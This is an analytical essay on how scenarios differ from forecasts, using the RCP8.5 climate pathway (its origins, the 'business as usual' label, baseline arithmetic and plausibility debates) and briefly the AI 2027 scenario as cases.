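# Reading scenarios as predictions: the RCP8.5 climate pathway and AI 2027

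## Scenarios, projections and forecasts

A scenario describes one way the future could go under stated assumptions, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. Military planners, oil companies, climate scientists and, more recently, AI researchers have written scenarios, usually because the future they are studying depends on choices nobody has made yet. People easily confuse scenarios with forecasts because both include dates and quantities, and because people tend to leave out a scenario's assumptions when they quote it, so that "if emissions follow this path, the world warms by more than 4 °C" becomes "the world will warm by more than 4 °C".

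Many readers have taken RCP8.5 and AI 2027 as predictions. RCP8.5 is a high-emissions pathway that climate researchers have used since 2011. AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a story about superhuman AI that gives dates for its events. Whether readers were wrong to take these scenarios as predictions depends on what each scenario's authors claimed, and those claims differed.

### The terms

The most careful definitions of a scenario come from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. Its glossary, *Annex I* (2022), defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a consistent set of assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change. It adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues,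 who design the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling under a project called ScenarioMIP, use almost the same wording in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026), but they call scenarios plausible *alternative* descriptions. "Alternative" means that a scenario normally belongs to a set and that its designers expect people to compare it with the others.

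Both definitions use the word "plausible", which Van Vuuren and colleagues take to mean having a non-negligible likelihood of occurring. They acknowledge that this is a subjective judgement. A scenario therefore involves a small claim about likelihood even when it is not meant as a forecast. A future with a 3% chance and one with a 60% chance might both count as plausible, and a reader can't tell from the word which is more likely.

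A projection is a model's estimate of what would happen if a scenario's assumptions held. The IPCC editors distinguish projections from predictions because projections depend on assumptions "that may or may not be realised". Suppose a climate model projects 4 °C of warming for a certain path of emissions, but emissions turn out much lower and the world warms by 2.5 °C. That outcome does not test the projection, because emissions did not follow the assumed path. The projection would have failed if emissions had followed the path and warming had been very different for reasons the model should have captured.

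Forecasts (or predictions, used here as a synonym) do not have this protection. Climate scientists make them too, mostly over shorter periods. The CPUC's *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms*, a guide from California's utilities regulator, quotes the IPCC, which defines a climate prediction as an estimate of how the climate will actually evolve from its present state over a season, a year or a decade. Such predictions usually come with probabilities. For 2100, climate scientists use projections instead, in large part because the climate then depends on how much fossil fuel people decide to burn in the meantime.

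The last term is baseline, which the IPCC also calls a reference scenario. It is the path against which researchers measure the effect of a policy, or of anything else they want to isolate. It need not be likely. Attribution researchers, for example, estimate how much of the observed warming people have caused by comparing the real past with an imagined one without human greenhouse gas emissions. In policy analysis, the baseline is often a future with no climate policy, or with only the policies already in place. People have used "business as usual" for both, and sometimes for the most likely future, which has caused a good deal of confusion.

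An unlikely baseline can still be useful, but its height affects how much a policy appears to achieve. In an example with invented numbers, a policy would bring yearly emissions down to 30 billion tonnes by 2050. That is a saving of 20 billion tonnes against a baseline of 50 billion, but 50 billion against a baseline of 80 billion. An analyst who wants to know what the policy will achieve therefore needs a baseline close to what would otherwise happen. Such a baseline has to meet the standard of a forecast, even if it is called something else.

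### Where scenario work came from

The method goes back to Herman Kahn, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, as an analyst and founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. Kahn and Anthony Wiener discuss it in a chapter of *The Year 2000* (1967), available from the Hudson Institute as *The Use of Scenarios*. They describe scenarios as attempts to set out a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation, such as a war. Critics had complained that scenarios could be so far from reality as to mislead. Kahn and Wiener replied that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device", and that analysts should not consider only the most probable developments, because history often takes turns that observers would have found implausible beforehand. They conceded that a scenario may be of little or no help with the possibilities it leaves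 out.

The oil company Shell began its first long-term studies of alternative futures in 1967, drawing on the Hudson Institute, according to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*. Pierre Wack, who ran much of this work, later explained in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) why Shell gave up its older system of six-year plans. He argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate, so managers come to rely on them, and they fail at the big shifts, when a company needs them most. Shell tried scenarios experimentally in 1971 and recommended them throughout the group in 1973, aiming to change how managers understood the oil market. Shell included one of the 1972 scenarios largely to show how implausible it was. Colleagues called it the "three-miracles" scenario because oil could stay plentiful only if three extremely unlikely things happened together.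 Working through it showed managers how much their own expectations had taken for granted.

The founders of scenario planning at Shell separated scenarios from forecasts in principle, and they had good reasons, but in practice they held views about likelihood and told their managers what those views were. By Wack's own account, his team thought one family of its 1972 scenarios, in which oil supply was disrupted, was the most likely outcome. By 1973 the planners regarded the disruption as certain and doubted only its date and size. They had expected it in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. It therefore seems a little too simple to say, as a 2013 Harvard Business Review article does, that Shell's scenario planning was never really about predicting the future.

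### From a story about society to a temperature

A figure for warming in 2100 comes at the end of a chain of calculations. The chain starts with a story about how many people there will be, how rich they will be, which technologies will be cheap and what governments will do about the climate. Modellers feed these assumptions into integrated assessment models, which are computer models of the economy, energy and land use, to obtain a path of emissions for carbon dioxide, methane and other gases. They then convert the emissions into concentrations in the air, allowing for the carbon dioxide that oceans, soils and forests take up. The concentrations determine the radiative forcing, which climate models use to calculate how temperature, rainfall and much else would respond.

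The "8.5" in RCP8.5 is a level of radiative forcing. The Earth gains energy from sunlight and loses it to space, and greenhouse gases reduce the loss. The IPCC defines forcing as the resulting change in the net flow of energy, downward minus upward, in watts per square metre. In RCP8.5, forcing in 2100 is 8.5 watts per square metre higher than in pre-industrial conditions, roughly the power of one household LED bulb for every square metre of the planet's surface. The number is not a temperature, and it does not indicate how likely the pathway is.

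Many different social and economic stories can lead to the same forcing. *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) explains that researchers fixed four levels of forcing first, then picked one emissions scenario to represent each, producing RCP8.5 and its three companions. Climate modellers needed inputs by 2010, in time for an IPCC report due in 2013, and a full set of stories would have taken too long. The scenario behind RCP8.5 had high population growth, slow technological progress and heavy coal use. Its successor, SSP5-8.5, reaches the same forcing from a world that is almost the opposite in some respects. Population peaks around 2050 and then falls, while the economy grows very fast on fossil fuels. Carbon dioxide emissions at the end of the century are about 20% higher than in RCP8.5, and emissions of other greenhouse gases are lower.

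One consequence is that an argument against a particular story does not by itself rule out the forcing. Somebody who shows that the world's population will not grow as the RCP8.5 modellers assumed has still to deal with the route through rapid economic growth. (Both routes need a large expansion of coal, and critics have mostly aimed there.)

The later steps, from emissions to forcing and from forcing to temperature, are uncertain as well. In the standard experiments with RCP8.5, climate modellers all used the same prescribed concentrations, which made their results easy to compare but hid the uncertainty in how emissions translate into concentrations. Hausfather reports that when researchers gave the models emissions instead, carbon dioxide ended up 44 parts per million higher on average, and the forcing was about 8.75 watts per square metre rather than 8.5. The difference is modest, but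 a given amount of emissions does not determine the forcing exactly, and neither does a given forcing determine the temperature. For this reason, Van Vuuren and colleagues now ask most modelling groups to start from carbon dioxide emissions. They expect this to produce a wider spread of results, which they regard as more honest.

### The two cases

RCP8.5 is the highest of four "representative concentration pathways" published in 2011; the others reach forcings of 2.6, 4.5 and 6.0. For forcing at the top of this range, the IPCC's best estimate is more than 4 °C of warming by the end of the century. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four modelled with no climate policy at all, and its creators said they attached "no likelihood or preference" to any of the scenarios. It nevertheless became the standard picture of where the world was heading. In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues, who were designing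 its successors, judged that emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5 had become implausible.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it builds ever more capable AI systems, in dated episodes starting in mid-2025. It has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The AI Futures Project published it, and its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander. They call the scenario their "best guess" and say "Our goal is predictive accuracy". They also say that it depicts one of many possible futures, and in November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, with their median estimates somewhat later. The website describes it as "A research-backed AI scenario forecast", combining two terms, "scenario" and "forecast", that the IPCC keeps separate.

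### Combining scenarios with probabilities

The relation between a conditional statement and a forecast has an exact form. Suppose somebody wants to know the probability of a harm, say the flooding of a certain port before 2100, and has several scenarios to hand. Then

P(harm) = sum over scenarios of P(harm given scenario) × P(scenario)

The first factor is the chance of the harm *if* that scenario comes about. The second is the chance *that* it comes about, which people often call the scenario's weight. With three scenarios and invented numbers the calculation looks like this:

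| Scenario | P(harm given scenario) | P(scenario) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Middle | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Mild | 5% | 35% | 1.75% |
| Total | | 100% | 23.75% |

The overall probability of the harm is about 24%. Most of it comes from the middle scenario, which is much less frightening than the severe one but twelve times as likely. A newspaper that reports only the severe scenario and treats it as the forecast will give the probability as 80%. It may quote that figure accurately, but it has changed the severe scenario's weight in the formula from 5% to 100%.

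If the second column is empty, there is no way to calculate an overall figure. It could be anywhere from 5% to 80%, depending on the weights. A plain average of the three scenarios gives about 38%, but this weights each scenario at one third, which is a judgement about likelihood that should be defended like any other.

The formula also requires that the scenarios do not overlap and that together they cover everything that could happen. Real sets of scenarios seldom meet this condition. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the future may fall outside their range, and each of their seven scenarios describes only one of many possible emissions paths. To use such a set in the formula, an analyst would have to treat each scenario as representing a range of similar futures and reserve some probability for futures the set does not cover.

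In the climate case, most of the science concerns what would happen if emissions followed a given path, and thousands of model runs bear on that question. The pathways' designers deliberately assign them no probabilities, because they think doing so takes subjective judgements that are not widely shared in their field. That choice has long been disputed. Kokotajlo and colleagues went further in AI 2027 by calling their story their best guess, which implies that it is likelier than its rivals. But a best guess among many possible futures can still have a low probability, which the phrase does not specify.

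Both works are therefore conditional, of the form "if this, then that". A reader can conclude that the outcome will happen only with some further reason to think the condition will hold.

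## How RCP8.5 came to be called business as usual

The phrase "business as usual" is older than RCP8.5. According to *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021), an essay by two long-standing critics of the high-emissions scenarios, the IPCC took the phrase from the scenario literature for its first report in 1990 and used it to describe where the world was heading. That report's business-as-usual scenario reached a forcing of 10 watts per square metre in 2100, higher than RCP8.5. The IPCC presented it alongside three scenarios with climate policy, so readers could at least see which path assumed no climate policy.

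Ten years later, in 2000, the IPCC gave up this arrangement and published a new set of scenarios. None included climate policy, and the IPCC attached no likelihood to any of them. The writing team concluded that a single "best guess" or business-as-usual scenario was "neither desirable nor possible". The team emphasised four scenarios, an even number, so that climate modellers would not be tempted to treat a middle one as the most likely. The IPCC had rejected the label eleven years before RCP8.5 appeared in print. The way researchers chose the four RCPs explains much of how the label came back.

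### Choosing the four pathways

Researchers drew the RCPs from several hundred emissions scenarios that energy modellers had published. They wanted a set that spanned the published range, with levels far enough apart for climate models to give clearly different results, as Hausfather explains. The strong forcing in a very high pathway also makes the human influence easier to distinguish from natural year-to-year variation in temperature and rainfall. Pielke and Ritchie add that a high pathway kept the new results comparable with those from earlier IPCC reports. These are good reasons to include a high pathway, but none of them concerns how likely it is.

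Each pathway was called "representative" because it stood for a larger group of published scenarios with similar forcing. About 40 published scenarios had a forcing close to that of RCP8.5, but more than 90% of the other scenarios without climate policy had lower emissions. Detlef van Vuuren and the other designers described RCP8.5 as a very high baseline in their 2011 overview of the pathways, which included a chart comparing it with the rest of the literature.

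### What RCP8.5 assumed

Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011), the modellers who built the scenario, give the fullest account of it in *RCP 8.5*. Working at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, they started from an updated version of a scenario in the IPCC's 2000 set. In RCP8.5, the world's population keeps growing and reaches 12 billion in 2100. The economy grows to about 250 trillion dollars (at 2005 prices), in the middle of the published range, but this is only about 20,000 dollars per person, well below the median in the literature. Poor countries hardly catch up with rich ones. International trade in energy and technology stays limited, so countries rely on their own fuels.

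Technology also improves slowly. The energy needed to produce a dollar of output falls by 0.5% a year, about half the rate from 1940 to 2000. Because the population is large and uses energy inefficiently, demand for primary energy (the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion) almost triples over the century.

Fossil fuels meet most of this demand because the modellers assumed that renewable technologies would get cheaper only slowly, by less than 10% for each doubling of capacity, and that companies could extract large amounts of unconventional oil and gas, from sources such as tar sands. Easily accessible oil still becomes scarce, oil and gas prices roughly double by mid-century, and coal fills much of the gap, partly as liquid fuel. Coal use rises almost tenfold by 2100. However, nuclear power and biomass provide much of the electricity after 2050.

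The scenario also includes substantial environmental policy. Riahi and colleagues built in existing and planned air-quality laws up to 2030, and assumed that countries would tighten controls further as they grew richer. They warned readers not to assume that the resulting fall in air pollution would happen by itself. People often call RCP8.5 a "no policy" scenario, which is shorthand for no *climate* policy.

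Keywan Riahi and colleagues wrote that RCP8.5 depicted "a relatively conservative business as usual case", in which a large and fairly poor population uses a great deal of energy. By writing "a" rather than "the", they presented RCP8.5 as one of many possible baselines. Riahi later told Hausfather that he had meant a case at the higher end of the range and wished he had been clearer.

### From "a baseline" to "the baseline"

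Every scenario in the IPCC's 2000 set was a baseline, meaning it assumed no climate policy. Researchers could see from the set that emissions without such policy might be high or fairly low. The RCPs mixed baseline and policy scenarios, and the model runs behind RCP2.6, RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 all included climate policy. Researchers who wanted to show what would happen without it, and who looked only at the labels, were left with RCP8.5.

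RCP6.0 could have served as a second baseline. Its forcing matched that of some published scenarios without climate policy, and the 2011 overview said it could be read as either a medium baseline or weak mitigation. Few users seem to have done so. There was no pathway between 6.0 and 8.5 to represent the middle of the no-policy range, which would have been the natural candidate for business as usual. Hausfather put the median baseline of the time at close to 7 watts per square metre, with about 4 °C of warming, in a January 2025 post quoted by the journalist Andrew Revkin in *The Old Worst-Case CO₂ Emissions Track Has Long Been History*.

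The designers had expected to fix this quickly, but the teams writing the full social and economic stories did not publish them until 2017. For most of a decade, climate modellers and the researchers who used their results had four levels of forcing and very little explanation of what would produce them. Many climate modellers did not miss the explanation, because a climate model gives the same results for the same emissions, whatever caused them. But researchers who used those results to make claims about harvests or house prices needed to know what sort of future they were describing. Glen Peters, a climate policy researcher in Norway, told Hausfather that only "a vanishingly small number" of modellers understood the background.

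Sources disagree about who first turned the description into a label. Pielke and Ritchie blame the IPCC. They say it named RCP8.5 as the only business-as-usual scenario of the four, but their essay quotes no passage where it did so. Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, replied in a letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Scenarios and Reality* (2021) that recent IPCC reports do not use the term. Both claims could be true if the IPCC used it in an earlier report and then stopped. Schmidt had written in *BAU wow wow* (2020) that the IPCC had suggested dropping the term in its latest report. There is much stronger evidence that individual researchers and journalists used the label.

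### Three meanings of one phrase

For a country that burned mostly coal in 2010 and introduced a carbon tax in 2015, business as usual could mean its emissions if it had never introduced the tax. It could also mean its emissions if the tax stays at its present rate and solar power keeps getting cheaper. Or it could mean whatever is most likely to happen, which might include a higher tax after the next election. The first of these emissions paths could be far above the other two.

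People have used the phrase in all three ways when writing about RCP8.5:

- **No climate policy.** Geraldi, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, called RCP8.5 a business-as-usual scenario "based on the absence of future efforts to reduce emissions".
- **Present trends continued.** E&E News, in *Worst climate scenario probably won’t happen, scientists say*, explained the label as the outcome the world will experience if current conditions continue. The climate scientist Michael Mann wrote of warming under "business-as-usual" climate policies in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020), by which he meant the policies already in force.
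- **The most likely future.** Pielke and Ritchie define business as usual as "an expectation of the most likely future", provided that nobody does anything to change it.

The last of these definitions is still conditional, since it describes what is most likely *if nobody acts*, but the condition is easy to overlook. In *How Could the IPCC Make an Error this Large?*, Pielke treats "baseline", "reference" and "business as usual" as names for where we are headed if we don't change course, and describes such scenarios as worlds without *further* climate policies. The word "further" makes a large difference, because a world without further policies keeps its existing ones and RCP8.5 has none.

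Some writers moved from one meaning to another within a single paper. Geraldi and colleagues advised marine biologists on how warm and acidic to make the water in their experiments. They began with the no-policy meaning, but a little later wrote that studying outcomes under RCP8.5 was "consistent with emission trajectories", which is a claim about the path the world was on. The slip probably did little harm, because they also called RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 probable and advised biologists to test conditions from all four pathways.

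The meanings were closer when Riahi and colleagues were writing. Few countries had serious climate policies in 2010, so a world without them looked much like a continuation of the present. The meanings diverged as governments acted and clean energy became cheaper. Schmidt writes in RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that it once made sense to explore a range of futures without climate policy, but that "'business' is no longer 'usual'".

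Chris Field of Stanford University and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, defended the label more strongly in a letter to Issues in Science and Technology. They wrote that describing RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway with no climate policies in place remained "100% accurate". This is right if "business as usual" means only that the scenario contains no climate policy. They also argued that until recently it had been reasonable to expect a no-policy future to look like RCP8.5. This claim is much harder to support, because even in 2011 most of the published no-policy scenarios had lower emissions. Field and McNutt conceded that the label was imprecise.

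### How many papers used it

The figures quoted for the use of RCP8.5 measure different things, and only one concerns the label "business as usual". Hausfather wrote in 2019 that "hundreds of different papers" had called RCP8.5 the business-as-usual outcome. He gave no method, so this is best read as an informed impression. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) also described the label as widespread in scientific and popular writing, but gave no number.

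Pielke and Ritchie searched Google Scholar for papers published between the start of 2020 and the middle of June 2021. They reported more than 8,500 papers, or over 100 a week, that used what they regard as implausible baselines. Almost 7,200 used RCP8.5 and nearly 1,500 used SSP5-8.5, and some presumably used both. The essay does not explain how they separated papers that used a scenario from papers that only mentioned it, and a Google Scholar search cannot do this by itself.

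The largest figure comes from the energy analyst Michael Liebreich, whom Revkin quotes. Liebreich found 105,000 papers in Google Scholar that mention RCP8.5, including 2,290 from roughly the first four months of 2026. He presents this as a count of mentions, so it includes papers that criticise the scenario and papers that use it alongside three others. Liebreich thinks many of the papers, "perhaps the majority", use the scenario inappropriately, but he does not report having read a sample of them, and we can learn very little about misuse from the total alone.

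In a 2021 letter to Issues in Science and Technology, Schmidt and his co-signatory compared this sort of counting to judging an article's honesty by how often the word "integrity" appears in it. The comparison is partly fair, because a researcher who wants to know how an ice sheet responds to strong warming can use RCP8.5 without believing that it will happen. A climate scientist who wrote to the magazine said they were doing something similar at the time, to study what happens as the Earth warms past certain temperatures.

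Searching for the label would also miss some of the papers that matter. *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors* (Moon, Chae and colleagues, 2021) modelled the damage that climate change would do in South Korea up to 2050. According to its abstract, the results with RCP8.5 show that damage "will continue to increase". The abstract does not call the pathway business as usual, but its wording would lead a reader who has never heard of RCP8.5 to take the projection for a forecast. A proper estimate of misuse would require drawing a random sample of papers and checking whether each paper's conclusion depends on RCP8.5 being likely.

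Pielke and Ritchie concluded from their numbers that the continuing misuse of scenarios was one of the most significant failures of scientific integrity of the century so far. They compared it with the publication of almost 900 papers on a supposed breast cancer cell line that really came from a skin cancer. Schmidt's letter called the comparison absurd. The comparison does seem flawed in an important way, because a finding about what would happen under RCP8.5 can be correct even if RCP8.5 is unlikely, whereas a finding about breast cancer is wrong if the cells came from a skin cancer. It fits better for papers that presented such findings as predictions, but nobody has established how many did.

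### How a high baseline inflates the benefit of a policy

The label does most damage when somebody subtracts. Economists usually measure the benefit of a climate policy as the damage it avoids:

benefit = damage under the baseline − damage with the policy

Governments use the same method for other rules. Pielke and Ritchie trace it to a 1981 executive order in which the Reagan administration required a cost-benefit analysis of federal regulations. Analysts compare a future without the regulation to one with it, and treat the first as a prediction of what would otherwise happen.

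Suppose that climate change would cost 10% of income under RCP8.5, 4% under the policies already in place, and 3% under a somewhat milder path that a new policy would bring about. (These damages are invented.)

| | RCP8.5 as baseline | Current policies as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Damage under the baseline | 10% | 4% |
| Damage with the new policy | 3% | 3% |
| Apparent benefit | 7 points | 1 point |

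The new policy saves 1% of income, but it appears to save 7% when RCP8.5 is the baseline. The other 6 points are the difference between RCP8.5 and current policies, which the world would get even without the new policy.

The error equals the damage under the assumed baseline minus the damage under the true one, which is 6 points here whatever the policy. The exaggeration is therefore largest, in relative terms, for policies that achieve little. The weak policy in the table appears to save seven times as much as it really does, while a stronger policy that cut damage to 1% would appear to save 9 points instead of 3, or three times as much. An analyst comparing the two would still rank them correctly, but could easily approve a weak policy that costs more than it saves.

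The error can also distort cost estimates. Riahi and colleagues used RCP8.5 as a baseline for mitigation scenarios, and found that bringing forcing down to 2.6 watts per square metre required the carbon intensity of the economy to fall six times as fast as in RCP8.5. They pointed out that a different baseline would have changed the measures and their costs. The more coal a baseline includes, the more has to be eliminated to meet the target. An inflated baseline may therefore make a given climate target look both more valuable and more expensive than it is, and neither effect is larger in general.

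Comparing RCP8.5 with a milder RCP creates a second problem. Richard Moss and colleagues, who set out the plan for the pathways in 2010, warned that RCP8.5 could not serve as the no-policy reference for the other three, because its assumptions about society and technology differ from theirs. Going from RCP8.5 to RCP4.5 therefore changes more than climate policy. If an analyst uses each pathway's own population and income figures, part of the difference in damage will come from one pathway having more people, or poorer ones. Riahi and colleagues avoided this by keeping their own storyline fixed and adding only a limit on emissions. An analyst can also use the same population with both pathways, as long as the choice is explicit, but this doesn't correct a baseline that is too high.

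Critics say that *Risky Business*, an American report on the economic costs of climate change, made both mistakes. The investor Tom Steyer, Michael Bloomberg and the former Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson each gave $500,000 to the project. In *Climate Cooking*, Heins repeats Pielke's criticism that the report presented RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome without action and treated moving from one RCP to another as something policy could achieve. This is an opponent's second-hand summary, so it is better evidence of the objection than of exactly what the report did.

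The US National Climate Assessment, a periodic federal report, is a more important case. It has compared damages under RCP8.5 with damages under RCP4.5. Liebreich, in the article that Revkin quotes, accuses the Assessment of using the difference to quantify the benefits of action. Schmidt's letter points out that the Assessment does not call RCP8.5 business as usual. That is a good answer to the charge of mislabelling, but it does not address how the difference is used. If everything else is held equal, the difference is a sound estimate of how much worse the higher pathway would be. It measures the benefit of acting only if the country and the world would otherwise follow RCP8.5. Readers will assume this unless the Assessment rules it out, whatever name it gives the pathway.

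### The 2020 comment in *Nature* and the replies to it

Hausfather and Peters made the best-known case against the label in a comment in *Nature* in January 2020, under the title "Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading". Their argument has roughly five steps, most of which appear in the passages that Revkin reprints:

1. Modellers intended RCP8.5 to explore an unlikely future with high risks.
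2. Many experts, policymakers and journalists have used it as the likely outcome without strong climate policy.
3. The world is moving away from it, because it needs a huge expansion of coal while clean energy is getting cheaper.
4. Policies already in place point to about 3 °C of warming.
5. Presenting the worst case as the most likely one does harm, since it can make people think the problem is beyond solving and lead to poor planning.

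They concluded that researchers and communicators should stop calling RCP8.5 business as usual and use a more realistic range of baselines. They also objected to contrasting the worst scenario with the most optimistic one, a practice they found in IPCC reports, among others, because it draws attention away from the more likely paths in between.

The word "unlikely" in the first step is slightly too strong. In 2011 the designers attached no likelihood to any pathway, although van Vuuren has since said that RCP8.5 was "never meant to be a business-as-usual scenario". The second step is well supported qualitatively, but not quantitatively. The third depends on evidence about coal and emissions that needs separate treatment.

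Mann disputed the fourth. He noted that the comment was an opinion piece that had not been peer-reviewed, and pointed instead to a peer-reviewed 2016 study by Joeri Rogelj and colleagues, who had estimated 3.2 °C of warming under current policies, with as much as a 17% chance of more than 4.1 °C. He thought even this might be too low, because their simple climate model left out carbon-cycle feedbacks, in which warming causes forests, soils and frozen ground to release more carbon. He was writing from Australia during that summer's fires, which by his account had released about twice as much carbon as the country's fossil fuels did in a year. The newest climate models also seemed to show more warming for the same emissions. Mann concluded that it was very difficult to rule out more than 4 °C under current policies, and that 3 °C would be catastrophic in any case.

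Mann's reply is a good reason not to treat 3 °C as a safe upper limit, but it is less effective against the rest of the argument. The feedbacks and the sensitivity of the climate enter the calculation after emissions. They would increase the warming from any pathway, including RCP8.5, without making RCP8.5's emissions more likely. A 17% chance of passing 4.1 °C, if one accepts that figure, means an 83% chance of staying below. Most people probably should worry about that 17%, and they can say so without calling it business as usual. Mann does not defend using the label for RCP8.5, and he agreed that efforts to cut emissions were starting to bend the emissions curve downward.

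Neither Mann nor Schmidt addressed the fifth step, which Hausfather and Peters presented only as something that could happen. The claim about poor planning follows fairly directly from the arithmetic of baselines. But the comment's critics could reasonably have asked for evidence that frightening scenarios make people give up, which is a question for psychologists.

Schmidt questioned how much the whole argument mattered. In *BAU wow wow* he proposed judging a scientific criticism by how much other people would have to rewrite because of it, from a sentence or two to every paper from scratch. If the only result was that researchers stopped saying "business as usual", he was fine with that, but thought it "just not very substantive".

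He is probably right about much of climate science. A paper on how Greenland's ice responds to strong warming would need at most a different adjective in its introduction. But if a paper uses RCP8.5 as the baseline for the money a policy would save, the savings have to be recalculated, and the main result may shrink severalfold. Schmidt later partly accepted this. In a May 2026 article for RealClimate, he still dismissed the fuss about RCP8.5 but acknowledged that consultants and banks had used climate projections "as if they were real predictions", and that people planning for adaptation had often assumed particular pathways were the most likely outcomes.

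## Whether RCP8.5 was ever a plausible future

A pathway can be a poor baseline and still describe a future that might happen. Some critics of RCP8.5 went further and argued, mostly on the basis of coal, that the world would never have followed it even without climate policy.

### The case against the coal

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi made this argument in a 2017 paper, which Pielke summarises in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*. They objected to a theory they called a "return to coal", in which the world relies more and more on coal as other fuels run short. The modellers who produced RCP8.5 used a computer model called MESSAGE and set no geological limit on the coal available in it. They projected the growth of China's coal use in the 2000s into the future and assumed that mines could meet the resulting demand. By Pielke's account, that demand came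 to about five times the world's proven coal reserves.

Coal also had to stay competitive, so investment in it kept getting cheaper in the model while solar, wind and nuclear power made little progress. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi concluded that RCP8.5 "does not provide a physically consistent worst case BAU trajectory", BAU being business as usual. (Writers give the increase in coal use as anything from fivefold to almost tenfold, probably because they count from different years.)

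The comparison with reserves doesn't settle whether RCP8.5 was plausible. Reserves are known deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology. Resources are deposits that nobody has found yet, or that would cost too much to extract today, and some of them become reserves when prices rise or techniques improve. Van Vuuren and colleagues use this distinction to defend the highest of their new scenarios, whose fossil fuel use is well above the estimated reserves but well below the estimated resources. If exceeding the reserves made a scenario implausible, this one would be implausible too.

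How far a scenario's coal use exceeds proven reserves still matters, and so does the price of coal. RCP8.5 required several times the proven coal reserves, and coal had to stay cheap enough to compete for most of a century while the alternatives stagnated. Each of these conditions might have been met, but it is much harder to believe that all of them would be.

### The exchange over fifteen years of emissions

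One argument that RCP8.5 was plausible is that cumulative emissions stayed close to it through 2020. In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, published in the journal PNAS, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) added up the carbon dioxide people emitted from 2005 to 2020, including emissions from land-use changes such as deforestation, and compared the total with the four RCPs. RCP8.5 came within 1% of the real total. The next closest was RCP2.6, the pathway with the strictest climate policy, which was 7.4% too low.

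Schwalm and colleagues then compared the pathways with two projections from the International Energy Agency (IEA). One assumed that governments would keep their current policies, and the other that they would also carry out their stated plans. The IEA figures covered only fossil fuels burned for energy, so the team added industrial emissions, at 10% of the total, and land-use emissions, which they estimated by extending the linear trend from 2005 to 2019. RCP8.5 was the best match for 2030 with both projections. The totals for 2050 fell between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, which reviewed the exchange in 2021, Schwalm and colleagues thought it prudent to plan with the higher pathway because the IEA's figures leave out the extra carbon dioxide that warming may release.

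Hausfather and Peters replied in the same journal that the match came from two errors that cancelled out. RCP8.5 had too much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and too little from land use. They also objected to the straight line, because estimates of land-use emissions are highly uncertain and the line had those emissions rising, whereas they fall in the RCPs and their successors. They calculated that both IEA projections were closer to RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 than to RCP8.5 in both 2030 and 2050. When they applied the same method to the newer pathways, SSP4-6.0 and SSP2-4.5 matched near-term emissions much better than SSP5-8.5 did.

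An example with invented numbers shows why cancelling errors matter. Suppose a pathway has 37 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels and 3 billion from land use, while the real figures are 35 and 5. Both add up to 40, but the totals will not keep matching. The pathway reaches its very high emissions in 2100 by multiplying the fossil part, and land-use emissions can't make up the difference for long because there is only so much forest to clear.

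In *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020), Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy maintained that total emissions to 2050 agreed better with RCP8.5 than with the other RCPs. According to the Consortium, they argued that what matters is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, whatever its source, and that RCP8.5 also matched measured concentrations most closely. They added that land-use emissions had repeatedly failed to peak when projected. They still considered RCP8.5 the best choice for assessing risks to mid-century.

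This defence of RCP8.5 for near-term work is reasonable but weaker than it seems. The Consortium notes that the pathways do not produce clearly different climates until close to mid-century. A planner studying heatwaves in 2035 would get similar projections from any pathway, so the close match gives little reason to prefer RCP8.5.

A match over fifteen years is almost no evidence of which pathway the world will follow to 2100, as the second place of RCP2.6 suggests. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 600 billion over fifteen years, so an error of 7.4% is only a little more than one year's emissions. The pathways separate later. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) puts emissions from 2024 to 2100 at about 7,600 billion tonnes in SSP5-8.5 and 673 billion in a new scenario that keeps warming below 2 °C, a difference of more than 170 years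 of emissions at today's rate.

Critics of RCP8.5 face the same difficulty. The Consortium cautions that recent trends may be a poor guide to emissions several decades away, and a plateau in coal use is a recent trend. Anyone who takes it as evidence about 2080 needs a reason to think it will last, and the best available reason is the falling cost of alternatives to coal.

### Estimates of its likelihood

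Schwalm and colleagues also cited a 2018 paper on the uncertainty of long-run economic growth, in which Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus estimated a 35% chance that emissions would exceed those of RCP8.5 by the end of the century. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) gives a much lower figure, using probabilistic projections from Resources for the Future, an American research institute. In those projections, the chance of emissions exceeding SSP5-8.5 in 2100 is well below 1%, whether the measure is carbon dioxide alone, all greenhouse gases, or the cumulative total. Even the 95th percentile is 53 billion tonnes a year below SSP5-8.5.

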